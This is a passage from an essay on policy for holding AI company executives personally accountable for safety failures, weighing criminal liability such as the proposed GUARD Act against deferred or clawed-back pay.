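A law could also send executives to prison. Slabe helped to introduce workplace manslaughter laws in Australia under which officers can be imprisoned for up to 25 years if negligence kills a worker. The US Supreme Court has upheld convictions of senior officers who neither committed an offence nor knew about it, but could have prevented it. One of them, the supermarket chain president John Park, was fined $250 over rats in a company warehouse. Logue and colleagues regard this doctrine as a narrow exception for minor health and safety offences, and oppose extending it to bad management.

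Their broader objection is that a serious crime usually requires the same person to do the forbidden thing and have a guilty mind. In a large company, senior people set the targets and junior people carry them out, so people in either group rarely meet both conditions. One search for prosecutions of bankers over the 2008 crisis found a single case. Since 2016, senior British bankers have risked up to seven years in prison for a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, but no prosecution is publicly known. Prosecutors would have an easier case against a chief executive who personally overruled his safety staff, as the Raine family alleges Sam Altman did.

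Few bills in Congress are aimed at individuals, but the GUARD Act, as Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025, could apply to them. It would fine any person up to $100,000 for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it risked encouraging minors to harm themselves or engage in sexual conduct. In federal law a "person" can be a company or a human being, so prosecutors could charge only the company. If they convicted an executive, Delaware law would probably not let the company reimburse her, because she could hardly claim she believed her conduct was lawful. The conviction would hurt her far more than the fine. Because the bill requires knowledge or recklessness, it would not punish honest mistakes, but it might reward executives who avoided asking questions.

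### Holding back executives' pay

A company could instead withhold part of an executive's pay for several years and cancel it if she neglected safety. She would bear the loss, and as the Wells Fargo board showed, nobody would have to sue her. But the company's board could make up her loss with a larger award the next year. Regulators ban listed US companies from reimbursing executives for pay they must return after an accounting correction, but no such rule covers safety failures at AI developers.

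Executives who lose pay whenever someone reports an incident have a reason to discourage reports. Rewarding completed tests and honest disclosure avoids that problem, but the board then needs outside evaluators to judge whether the tests were any good. Deferring pay also makes it less profitable to take a risk and leave before the harm appears, provided the wait is long enough. In 2025, British regulators cut the longest wait for senior bankers' bonuses to four years.

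Microsoft has tried linking pay to security. After hackers broke into its systems, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024. He received a bonus of $5.2m instead of about $10.7m. His total pay still rose by 63%, to $79.1m, because of his large share awards.

Pay-based penalties would have even less effect on executives who take little pay. OpenAI's tax filing for 2023 lists Sam Altman's pay as $76,001. A penalty of five years' pay at that rate would be about $380,000, and even three times that, $1.14m, would be trivial for a billionaire. To deter founders and other very rich executives, a penalty would have to depend on their wealth or take away something other than money, such as the right to run an AI company.
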